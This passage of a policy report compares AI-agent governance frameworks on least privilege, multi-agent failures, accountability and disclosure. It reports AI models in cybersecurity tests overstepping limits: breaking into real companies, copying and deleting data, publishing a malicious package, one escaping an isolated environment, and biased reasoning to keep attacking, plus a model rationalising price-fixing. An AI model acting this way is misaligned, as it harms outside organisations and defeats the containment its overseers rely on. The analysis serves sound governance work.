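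| Human oversight | An agent takes a serious action without proper review | Approval at set points, autonomy that grows with reliability | Common, but approving every action is already under strain |

### Least privilege: wide agreement, poor practice

Least privilege has the strongest support. Singapore's IMDA and cyber security agency recommend it, as does China's industry ministry, which tells deployers not to give agents administrator rights. Developers have also built it into products. OpenAI's Codex, for example, runs with network access off by default and can edit files only in its current workspace.

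*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of separate permissions for every task to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's access before each task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. The study found this feasible, though some obstacles to deployment remain. The approach is attractive mainly because an agent cannot misuse a password it never receives, however capable it becomes.

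The companion report's authors want permissions to change as a task proceeds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a system can limit an agent. For the agent that buys cake ingredients, they might work like this:

- **Available tools:** the agent can use a grocery shop's ordering page but not an airline's.
- **Use of a tool:** it can use the payment tool only at checkout.
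- **Details of an action:** it can pay only the chosen shop, and only up to the budget.
- **Data returned:** it sees prices and stock, but not the user's old orders.
- **Delegation:** a second agent that compares prices does not get the payment card.

Isolation limits the damage if an agent's permissions fail. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private data it can read, and one that can change system files might remove the network restrictions.

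Despite this agreement, organisations often fail to apply least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. Another found excessive permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a platform for software developers. Agents can make the problem worse by choosing powerful tools unnecessarily. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of cases.

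Researchers also lack agreed criteria for judging whether a least-privilege system works well. A system that refused every request would stop every attack but be useless, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped. A program that sets permissions from the wording of a task can make mistakes, because the wording may be ambiguous or an attacker may have manipulated it.

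### Why older security controls are easier to agree on

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners offers one explanation, that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". Agents run on computers and use networks, so organisations can extend controls they already have. Access limits, identity checks and logs have established tools and standards. The companion report likewise finds that developers have more compatible tools for principles that come from existing security engineering.

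People can also support these controls without agreeing on why an agent is most likely to misbehave. A $50 spending limit blocks a $1,000 plane ticket whether the agent misunderstood its user, obeyed an attacker or pursued a goal of its own. Supporters don't need to share political values either. A Chinese ministry and an American company can both oppose giving agents administrator rights while disagreeing about what agents should be allowed to say.

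The cyber agencies warn that rules designed for people do not always suit agents, so familiar controls still need some adaptation. For example, an employee may keep the same login for years, but an agent can create and delete several helpers during one task. Permanent logins for those helpers would be impractical, so they need credentials that expire quickly.

### Multi-agent stability: agreement on the problem

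Multi-agent stability means that a group of agents can withstand failures that arise from their interactions. Governments increasingly recognise these failures as a problem, but much of the official support that the companion report cites is not a tested solution. Some of it comes from a request for comment in which the US government asked about multi-agent threats, and some from NIST reports that were still being planned.

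The proposed controls are mostly meant to stop a fault from spreading. OWASP recommends caps on how much damage one fault can do, and automatic checks on sensitive actions. For example, if an agent invented an inventory figure, a purchasing agent might try to order 5,000 boxes when the company needs 100. A cap of 200 would limit the excess to 100 boxes. Anthropic's system for managing agents limits how many can run at once and how far they can pass work on. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own operating system kernel, so that a crash in one does not bring down the others.

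These measures are sensible, but they work best when one organisation controls all the agents. A cap on orders would not stop competitors' pricing agents from colluding. Testing those agents together would require the competitors to cooperate, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. Reid and colleagues therefore treat agents under a single organisation separately from those under shared or multiple authorities. The companion report acknowledges that no single party can put all the necessary controls in place, but it does not establish who should organise the rest.

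### How independent is the agreement?

The companion report treats it as a sign of convergence when several sources have "independently implemented or recommended" a principle. Ten independent recommendations would be good evidence that experts had reached the same conclusion for different reasons, but the evidence would be much weaker if the documents had borrowed from one another, and there are several signs that they did.

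IMDA's further reading includes Google's paper on agent security and several OWASP guides. Its acknowledgements name Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. On least privilege, the companion report cites IMDA's framework and documents from Google, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent and OWASP, without accounting for these connections. IMDA may still have taken the principle from elsewhere, since its footnote on least privilege refers to the consultancy PwC and the idea was familiar long before any of these documents.

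OWASP is probably the most important shared source. The joint guidance recommends its work for identifying threats, and the companion report draws on both OWASP and the joint guidance for its initial list of hazards. OWASP produced its list of agent risks with more than 100 experts, so it reflects more than one company's view. But when the list was launched, OWASP (2025) highlighted hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools, and abuse of identities and privileges. Frameworks that start from this list are likely to concentrate on attackers too. They may also soon share more of their controls, since OWASP (2026) has introduced an Agent Control Standard.

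One reason for the borrowing is that few other sources existed. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* finds that, among the frameworks it compares, all those that cover agents directly date from 2025 or later, and every binding framework was completed before or while agents became common. The shortage is clearest for groups of agents. IMDA's section on multi-agent risk cites a report from the Gradient Institute, which later produced Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government. Singaporean and Australian advice on the subject therefore draws partly on the same institute's work.

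Some of the legal support is also indirect. The companion report cites Article 13 of the EU's AI Act in favour of traceable identities for agents. That article requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to understand and use their output. The report argues that agents need identities to meet this requirement. This is a plausible interpretation, but EU lawmakers did not say this about agents.

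#### IMDA's two roles

IMDA wrote one of the frameworks and helped run the process that compared them. One of its officials sat on the Consensus's steering committee, and its staff held two of the seven writing coordinator posts and four of the seven secretariat places. The companion report cites IMDA's framework, or its case study on OpenClaw, as official support for six of the ten principles. IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework the day after the meeting ended.

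Singapore also had an interest in reaching agreement. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and said Singapore aimed to support AI adoption by increasing confidence. None of this shows that IMDA dictated the result. The contributors included people from rival companies and countries, and the other four principles have official support from outside IMDA. But IMDA helped write the report, so IMDA's own framework is not independent confirmation of it.

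#### Did engineers reach the same answers separately?

Competing companies have built similar controls, which is the best reason to think the frameworks agree for reasons other than citing one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all run agents in isolated environments, and Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud both manage agents' identities. A working sandbox takes far more time and money than a footnote and can make a product less convenient, so companies would be unlikely to build one merely because another document recommended it.

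This is stronger evidence than the citations, but the companies aren't fully independent. Their engineers learned from the same tradition of computer security, and they can read one another's published designs. Some similarities are deliberate. For example, OpenAI and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, use the same technical standard to show that a web request came from a particular agent. The shared standard lets websites check many agents in the same way, but its adoption by two companies doesn't show that they reached the same idea independently.

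Similar products show that a control is practical and that developers expect it to help, but not how much harm it prevents. The agreement on least privilege is fairly convincing because computer security has used the principle for decades and competing companies have recently worked on it. The case for multi-agent stability is weaker because it has fewer working controls and the documents rely more on a small body of research.

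### Shared controls, different harms

Frameworks can agree on a control without agreeing on whom it should protect. The cyber agencies want logs so that organisations can trace intruders and faults, while the EU wants records from high-risk systems partly to identify dangers to the people those systems affect. Both would support an audit log, but they might disagree about which events it should record and who should be able to read it.

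The companion report excludes two kinds of harm that its controls would often miss. One comes from **misaligned goals in agents that work as engineered**. Suppose a company rewards its customer service agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to discourage people from complaining. It could do this even with minimal permissions, a verified identity and a complete log. The joint guidance, one of the companion report's sources, includes misaligned goals and deception. The companion report touches on them when it warns that agents may resist shutdown, and the main Consensus report recommends research on loss of control, but the ten principles offer no general remedy for a badly chosen goal.

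The other exclusion is **harm that spreads through society to uninvolved people**. For example, small shops could close because they lose their customers to shopping agents, even if users are happy with every purchase. The companion report acknowledges that following all ten principles would not rule out such harm, and it calls for more research.

General AI policy has a similar imbalance. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that at most 34 US federal documents mention multi-agent risks, compared with 267 that mention governance failures. It also found that few cover concentration of power, inequality or environmental harm. These documents concern AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agent frameworks. But they suggest that the companion report's technical focus is not the only reason it omits wider social harms.

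## Which harms each framework catches: three worked examples

Frameworks that recommend the same controls can still differ widely in how they treat a harm once it has happened. This section applies them to three cases: an unwanted plane ticket, software that raises rents across a market, and AI models that broke into real companies during tests. For each case, it compares whether the frameworks name the harm, whom they hold responsible and what they would have required.

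### The plane ticket to Japan

The ticket is the easiest case, because one agent harmed one user through one purchase. Shavit and colleagues invented the example, but other frameworks describe the same fault. IMDA, for example, warns of "semantic misalignment", in which an agent misreads what its user wants and makes a plan that contradicts it.

Whether IMDA's advice would have stopped the purchase depends on how much human involvement the deployer chose. If the agent and a person work together, the agent asks before making any payment. If the agent works alone and a person approves only critical steps, it asks before payments above a set amount, so a $1,200 ticket would go through if the deployer had set the limit at $2,000. If a person only observes, the agent doesn't ask. IMDA does recommend approval for irreversible actions, which should include buying a nonrefundable ticket, but it leaves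 the amounts to the deployer.

Google's spending limit would stop the purchase, and Google DeepMind's ethics report would have the assistant check with its user first. The six cyber agencies want organisations to start with low-risk tasks, so they would probably oppose giving an agent a payment card at first. China's Opinions give users the final say, but here it would come too late. The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among these documents, but it requires the least here because a shopping agent doesn't usually count as high-risk.

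Most of this advice is about prevention. Only Shavit and colleagues directly address who should pay for the ticket once the user has it. Their principle that every direct harm should have an accountable party applies here, but it doesn't settle who should pay if everyone followed good practice. They also mention a more radical proposal from legal scholars, to give agents legal personhood and make insurance compulsory. The insurance seems more useful than the personhood. A law could require deployers to insure their agents, as drivers insure their cars, and the user could then claim for the ticket without proving that anyone was careless.

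No government framework in the comparison gives the user a right to a refund. The user has to rely on the airline's terms, the contract with the deployer and ordinary consumer law.

### Software that sets rents

Chan and colleagues used rent-setting software as an example of systemic harm in 2023. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, and that the software used the data to help them all charge more. The department added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. RealPage denied breaking the law.

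RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025, subject to a court's approval. The terms bar RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. The company may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine to the department and admitted no wrongdoing. In a class action brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed in October 2025 to pay a total of over $141 million. That month, New York State passed a law against landlords using software to coordinate rents.

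Competition law and a new housing law produced these results for tenants. The agent frameworks would have helped them much less, partly because many don't cover this kind of software. RealPage's product recommends a rent, and the landlord decides whether to charge it. Chan and colleagues would consider the software less agentic for that reason, but they wouldn't exclude it. IMDA concentrates on agents built on generative AI, and Google DeepMind's report covers only assistants that people can instruct in ordinary language.

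A landlord could, however, give the same job to an agent built on a language model, which most of the definitions would cover. Such agents might collude without anybody sharing confidential data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, mentions as an example of biased reasoning a simulated business test in which the model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. The RealPage settlement would be a poor precedent for such a case. It restricts what data the software may use, so it would not obviously cover separate agents that learn to follow each other's public prices, as the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations apparently did.

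Suppose ten landlords each use a pricing agent and follow every common recommendation. The agents have minimal permissions, verified identities and complete logs, and a manager approves each new rent. All ten agents raise the rent on a $2,000-a-month flat by 3 percent, which costs each tenant $720 a year. Human approval would have stopped the plane ticket purchase because the person approving it would also have had to pay for it. The managers have no such reason to refuse, since their companies receive the extra rent.

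The frameworks also disagree about whether anyone has done wrong:

- Hammond and colleagues' report on groups of agents names the harm most clearly, as collusion. It looks to regulators and further research for remedies, because no single landlord may have intended the result.
- IMDA names it too, with an example about competitors' pricing agents. But it holds each organisation accountable for its own agents, and each landlord's agent may look harmless when examined alone.
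- Google DeepMind's report would count it as a case of users gaining at society's expense. Its authors mostly ask developers to consider such effects.
- Shavit and colleagues' principle of accountability would probably not apply, because it is limited to direct harm. A tenant could not trace the higher rent to a particular action by a particular agent.
- The six cyber agencies don't discuss collusion over prices, and China's Opinions are mainly concerned with other harms.
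- The EU's AI Act does not list rent-setting among its high-risk uses. EU competition law could still apply.

Chan and colleagues' proposal for a regulator that approves algorithms before release is the one most likely to have helped. But it would work only if the regulator studied what happens when many landlords use the software at once, since a trial with one landlord might show nothing unusual.

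### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic's assessment mentions price-fixing only briefly. It is mainly about four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

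The damage was real, though limited. One model mistook a real company for the fictional one because they shared a name, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems.

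Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described the events as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September the company instead blamed biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic had at first found it encouraging that an internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real. But when the researchers reran the model from points in that incident, it usually continued the attack.

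Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. But its tests before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. In every case the newer models first correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

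Other developers had similar incidents with the same outside testing company, Irregular. *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a weakness in one company's systems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and stopped when it identified the companies as real. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after finding a way out of an isolated environment, whereas the models in the other incidents had an open connection that nobody had noticed.

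#### Who answers for a test

Most frameworks divide responsibility among a developer, a deployer and a user. During these tests, no customer had deployed the models and no user had given them a task. The only outsiders were the testing company and the victims, and the testing company doesn't fit any of the usual roles well. It built the exercises in which the models acted, so it had some of a deployer's control, but it wasn't offering an agent to anyone.

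The companies' statements reflected this uncertainty. ABC7 San Francisco quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the problem to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, and said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Shavit and colleagues had warned of such disputes over blame.

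Their principle that somebody must be accountable for every direct harm covers these cases, because it applies whether or not the agent is on sale. Their practices fit less well. The first is to test an agent in realistic conditions before relying on it, but in these cases the realistic test caused the harm. Their warning that a sandbox might not contain a highly capable agent is more relevant, although in the Irregular incidents the containment was faulty from the start.

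Chan and colleagues' account of agency explains the behaviour well. The exercises were badly underspecified, since they set a goal but no method or boundary. Chan and colleagues also discuss a "responsibility gap" between engineers and the distant effects of what they build, and insist that responsibility stays with people. Requiring a regulator to approve models before release might have helped the tenants, but it would have come too late for these victims, because the regulator would need test results to decide and the danger came from the tests themselves.

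Guidance for organisations that use agents recommends the right controls but isn't written for the developers in this case. IMDA addresses organisations "looking to deploy agentic AI". Its advice to check outside suppliers and isolate agents would have helped the developers, but they were testing models, not deploying them in a business. Google's security paper is likewise for people who build agent products. The Berkeley profile fits this case better because it gives developers duties and covers loss of control at length, but it is voluntary.

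The six cyber agencies' joint guidance covers organisations that run agents, which could include a developer running a test. Its main rule, to start with low-risk tasks, does not help a developer who needs to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The British agency's August advice fits much better because it calls for layered isolation and for agents that outsiders can identify. Identifiable agents would have mattered to the victims, since the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

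How soon the public found out depended largely on the developer. Anthropic announced its first three cases within a week of finding them. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to Sabin, but Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary. Google did contact the companies whose systems its model had entered.

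In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to report serious incidents to the authorities. But the framework covers only OpenAI's models, and it mainly addresses severe harms, whose threshold is far above anything known to have happened here. A public authority that wants to hold any of these developers responsible will probably have to use the EU's AI Act.

#### The EU's research exemption

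The Act might not apply. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before they reach the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably puts OpenAI's incident outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives a second reason. The duties for the most powerful models begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never released.

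There are at least three arguments on the other side.

**The models were not confined to a laboratory.** The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real companies. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended these models to leave the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the British government, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The argument would be stronger for that test, but the EU might have difficulty applying its law because the tester was a British public body.

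Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system inside its own company. This argument makes sense for a coding agent that employees use every day, but it is less persuasive for an exercise meant only to measure what a model could do.

**The breach may lie in the risk assessment.** *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. On this view, the Commission could ask whether a developer understood the dangers of a model it then sold, without having to regulate the exercise itself.

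The third argument looks the most promising, and it seems to fit Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Three of Anthropic's four incidents involved versions of models it later released (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5). But lawyers could reply that a failure during exempt research is itself exempt.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents "without undue delay". It is similarly unclear whether a developer that releases a model in June must report what an early version did in a test in April. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web notes that no deadline obviously applies when a model does something unintended without a concrete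 consequence. Such a near miss could reveal the same fault as the break-ins, which did have consequences.

The Commission has begun to test these limits. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its requests to leading developers, the office asks, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot escape. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

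An agent can be more dangerous before its release than after it, because a developer may remove a model's safeguards during a test to see what it can do. This weakens the case for a broad research exemption. Such an exemption is sensible when the research can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory, since it spares developers paperwork for experiments that may come to nothing.

### Nine harms in ten frameworks

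The three cases involve only some of the harms the frameworks discuss. The table below covers nine. **C** (central) means the document treats the harm as a main subject and recommends a way to deal with it. **M** (mentioned) means the document mentions the harm, or a closely related one, but gives it less weight. A dash means the harm is absent.

| Framework | Error | Unauthorised action | Hijacking | Bias | Manipulation of users | Job loss | Concentrated power | Multi-agent failure | Loss of control |
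|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | M | – | – | M | M | M | C | M | M |
| Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI), 2023 | C | M | M | – | – | M | M | M | M |
| Google DeepMind's ethics report, 2024 | M | M | M | M | C | C | M | C | M |
| Google's security paper, 2025 | M | C | C | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Berkeley profile, 2026 | C | M | C | C | M | M | M | M | C |
| IMDA (Singapore), version 1.5, 2026 | C | C | C | C | – | M | – | C | – |
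| Six cyber agencies, 2026 | M | C | C | – | – | – | – | C | M |
| China's Opinions, 2026 | M | C | M | – | C | – | – | M | M |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | – | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | C |
| EU AI Act | M | M | M | C | C | – | – | – | M |

The table omits Hammond and colleagues' report because it covers only one of the columns by design, and the replies to the US government because the government chose the questions. The dashes are the least certain entries, since a long document may mention a harm in a sentence that is easy to miss.

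**Loss of control** is the hardest column to fill in. Here it means an agent resists or escapes its human supervisors. IMDA gets a dash because it doesn't list this among its harms, although its case study on OpenClaw says an agent should not be able to change its own shutdown switch. A reader who judged frameworks by their controls would give IMDA an M. Google's security paper uses the term "rogue actions", which sounds like loss of control but covers misunderstandings and hijacked agents. Shavit and colleagues include the ability to stop an agent among their seven practices, and might deserve a C, but they say these practices would not be enough against catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act gets an M for a few references in its preamble and its general duties for powerful models.

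The break-ins themselves are hard to place in this column. Tech Policy Press reports that experts said the Hugging Face incident illustrated the risk of losing control over advanced AI. But the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases did not try to evade oversight, so those cases are better examples of unauthorised action. A framework designed only for agents that rebel against their supervisors may miss an agent that does great damage while trying to finish its assignment.

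**Job loss** has one C, for Google DeepMind's report, which has a chapter on employment. Shavit and colleagues also discuss the subject, but none of their seven practices addresses it. Chan and colleagues mention that agents need less human labour, mainly as a reason companies will build them. IMDA's M is generous, because IMDA worries that employees will lose skills as agents take over entry-level work, not that they will lose their jobs.

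**Concentrated power** is central only for Chan and colleagues. Both the Berkeley profile and Shavit and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which some people or firms have more or better agents than others. Google DeepMind's report could arguably be marked C, since it describes how dependence on an assistant gives its developer power over the user, but it focuses there on the harm to that user. None of the four government documents covers the subject, though governments may deal with it elsewhere, as the EU does through competition law.

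**Multi-agent failure** includes both faults that spread between connected agents and collusion between agents. The cyber agencies get a C for spreading faults, but they don't discuss collusion, so their guidance would do little for tenants. IMDA covers both, though its controls are much better suited to spreading faults. Chan and colleagues get an M for their rent example, in which many landlords rely on one system. This isn't strictly a failure between agents, but it leaves tenants in much the same position as collusion would.

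**Manipulation** fits awkwardly in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework because the framework's example is election interference, which threatens the public more than the person using the agent. The EU's AI Act and China's Opinions have a C because they address vulnerable users. Chan and colleagues have an M because they warn that a recommender system might change people's tastes to keep them engaged. They treat this as an example of systemic harm rather than a separate subject.

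For **error**, the EU's AI Act gets only an M. The Act has many rules on accuracy and human oversight in high-risk systems, and a C would be fair for an agent that screens job applicants. But most everyday mistakes, including the plane ticket purchase, fall outside those rules.

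## How far incentives explain the differences

Few of the frameworks cover concentrated power in much detail, and Google's security paper leaves out job loss and manipulation, which Google DeepMind's ethics report had discussed at length a year earlier. Authors may avoid harms that it would be against their own interests to discuss. Some evidence supports this, but several more ordinary reasons could lead to much the same omissions.

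### What each explanation predicts

Developers may want to limit their liability and protect their sales, and a detailed account of a harm could help someone sue them or could put off customers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that such incentives may keep companies from thoroughly studying their products' effects or publicising what they find. If so, we would expect developers to write mostly about harms caused by attackers or careless users and about faults that a product feature can fix. We would also expect them to say little about the harms of a successful product, such as emotional dependence or lost jobs, and to leave many of the duties to deployers and users.

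Governments may want businesses to adopt AI. If so, they would concentrate on dangers that deter businesses, such as leaks and hijacked agents, and pass over harms that adoption itself might cause. But officials also work for agencies with specific mandates, so they would list the harms their agency is responsible for, even if the resulting advice slows adoption.

Academics build careers on new ideas, and a paper that names a new kind of harm may attract more attention than one that confirms a known kind. If this incentive shapes academic frameworks, we would expect them to contain long lists, new terms and harms that nobody has yet observed, with less about routine faults and who should fix them.

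The differences might also have little to do with incentives. They could reflect when each framework was written. In 2023 there were few agents and few incidents, so authors had to speculate, whereas authors in 2026 could concentrate on what had already gone wrong. The differences could also reflect the intended reader, since an engineer needs to know which permissions to remove, while a policymaker may care more about unemployment. The type of agent could matter too, because a personal assistant that talks to the same user every day might encourage dependence, while an agent that processes invoices is more likely to leak financial records.

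The intended reader seems to explain a good deal of the difference in which harms the documents cover. Of nine common harms, from ordinary errors to loss of control, Chan and colleagues' paper and OpenAI's 2023 white paper each cover seven. The Berkeley profile and Google DeepMind's ethics report cover all nine. The two developer documents for a wide audience are as broad as the two academic ones. Google's security paper, which is for engineers, covers three of the nine, and OpenAI's account of how it complies with the law covers two. The Berkeley profile doesn't fit this pattern well, because it is a manual for companies and still covers all nine. With so few documents, it is also hard to separate the effect of the intended reader from that of the date, since the two broad developer documents are the two oldest.

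### Do companies avoid awkward harms?

Before AI agents became common, companies' documents on AI ethics already covered fewer topics on average than those from governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. Of these, 54 came from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from NGOs, a group that included universities. Two researchers scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. On average, government documents covered 16.6 topics, NGO documents 15.5 and company documents 12.

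The companies tended to stress problems that seem to have a technical solution, such as bias and lack of transparency. A wish to protect sales would explain this, but a simpler explanation may be that they covered fewer topics because they wrote less. Company documents averaged 14 pages, compared with 39 for governments and 46 for NGOs. When companies did discuss a topic, they went into about as much depth as the others. They also ranked deception and manipulation relatively high among their priorities, which would be surprising if they were trying to avoid awkward subjects.

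Schiff and colleagues suggest that organisations may differ in what they think they are responsible for. A company might see its duties as mainly to customers and shareholders, and leave unemployment to the government. This explanation is hard to distinguish from self-interest, because organisations often benefit from taking a narrow view of their responsibilities.

Research papers are another way to check what companies study. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to high-risk uses and effects. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

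Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with these subjects. University researchers mostly neglected them too, so a company's wish to protect itself can't be the whole explanation. The difference between companies and universities also varies a lot by subject, as a calculation from the study's counts shows:

| Subject | Share of 1,527 company papers | Share of 3,578 university papers |
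|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Influence on users and related behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The figures for accuracy fit the idea that companies protect sales, because customers want a product that makes fewer mistakes. They fit less well with the idea that companies limit liability, since a customer might sue over those mistakes. Companies devoted about as large a share of their papers to flattery and persuasion as universities did, though the company share is only six papers. Misinformation fits the incentive explanation best, as companies studied it about a third as often as universities did.

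Overall, companies devoted 16 percent of their research to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent at universities. Strauss and colleagues also blame the neglect of everyday harms partly on what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic dangers from the model itself. A researcher who sincerely holds this view might ignore misinformation for reasons unrelated to profit. The study's keyword search also misses papers that use different words, and the study leaves out unpublished research and job loss. The papers concern generative AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

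Developers have published on several harms that they supposedly have reason not to discuss. OpenAI's white paper discusses job loss, and Google DeepMind's ethics report says that a company might design an assistant to keep its users dependent. Anthropic has acknowledged that biased reasoning contributed to its models' break-ins. Incentives can still influence how often developers discuss such harms or what they do about them.

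### What product teams put first

Interviews are better evidence of motive than published documents, because people can explain their own choices. *The Perils of Agency* draws on interviews with 35 people from different IBM product teams, all of whom had built agents for users and worked on the risks. Each participant ranked five risks, picked at random from those they considered relevant, and explained how their team had tried to control one risk.

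Business success was central to how participants ranked risks. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its job, 13 whether it would put users off, and 9 whether it mattered to clients or current business goals. One gave low priority to the danger that an agent might exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". Participants also had reasons to put off safety work. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost, and 12 said that safeguards could make an agent less useful. Another 15 described risks in parts of the product that belonged to somebody else, or that they did not see as their responsibility.

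The participants' main concerns did not include job loss or the privacy of end users, although a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries had found job availability and privacy among the public's top worries about AI. The contrast is weaker for privacy, since 14 participants worried about agents leaking company secrets or personal information. The researchers suggest that the process for identifying risks gave participants few occasions to raise wider harms, rather than concluding that they were unaware of them.

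Two findings don't fit the simplest version of the incentive explanation. Eleven participants gave a risk more weight because breaking the rules could have legal or financial consequences. Liability can therefore encourage a company to reduce a harm, even if it also discourages it from writing about that harm. Participants also tended to rank a risk higher when nobody fully understood how to reduce it, which would be surprising if they only wanted problems with easy fixes.

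Inexperience was another obstacle. Nine participants said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, and 13 said that mature controls did not exist. Participants might have missed some harms even if the business had strongly encouraged them to look for them. All 35 worked for one company, and the three people who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, though colleagues from outside IBM helped to develop the themes. All the participants had also worked on risk, so the average product team may give risk less attention than they did.

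### What companies disclose about safety

If companies wanted to protect sales, they might advertise what their agents can do and say little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* provides some support for this. It covers 30 agents, with eight fields for each on safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields. Nine agents had published capability test scores, and five had published results from internal safety tests. That gap is modest, however, and at least 16 agents had neither.

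Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported on safety most thoroughly, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight fields. These companies have a great deal of money to lose, so fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for who discloses most. Their openness isn't proof of better motives either, because large companies can afford to write more reports and a reputation for safety may help them sell.

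The type of agent seems to matter as well. Information was missing from 66 percent of the safety fields for business agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. Companies also meant different things by safety. Those that train the leading models reported on catastrophic risks and misuse, while business platforms concentrated on data security and compliance with standards. But the type of agent partly overlaps with incentives, because a business platform has good reason to supply the certificates its customers ask for.

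All these figures describe what companies had made public by the end of 2025. A company may test its agent carefully and publish nothing. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

### Governments and academics

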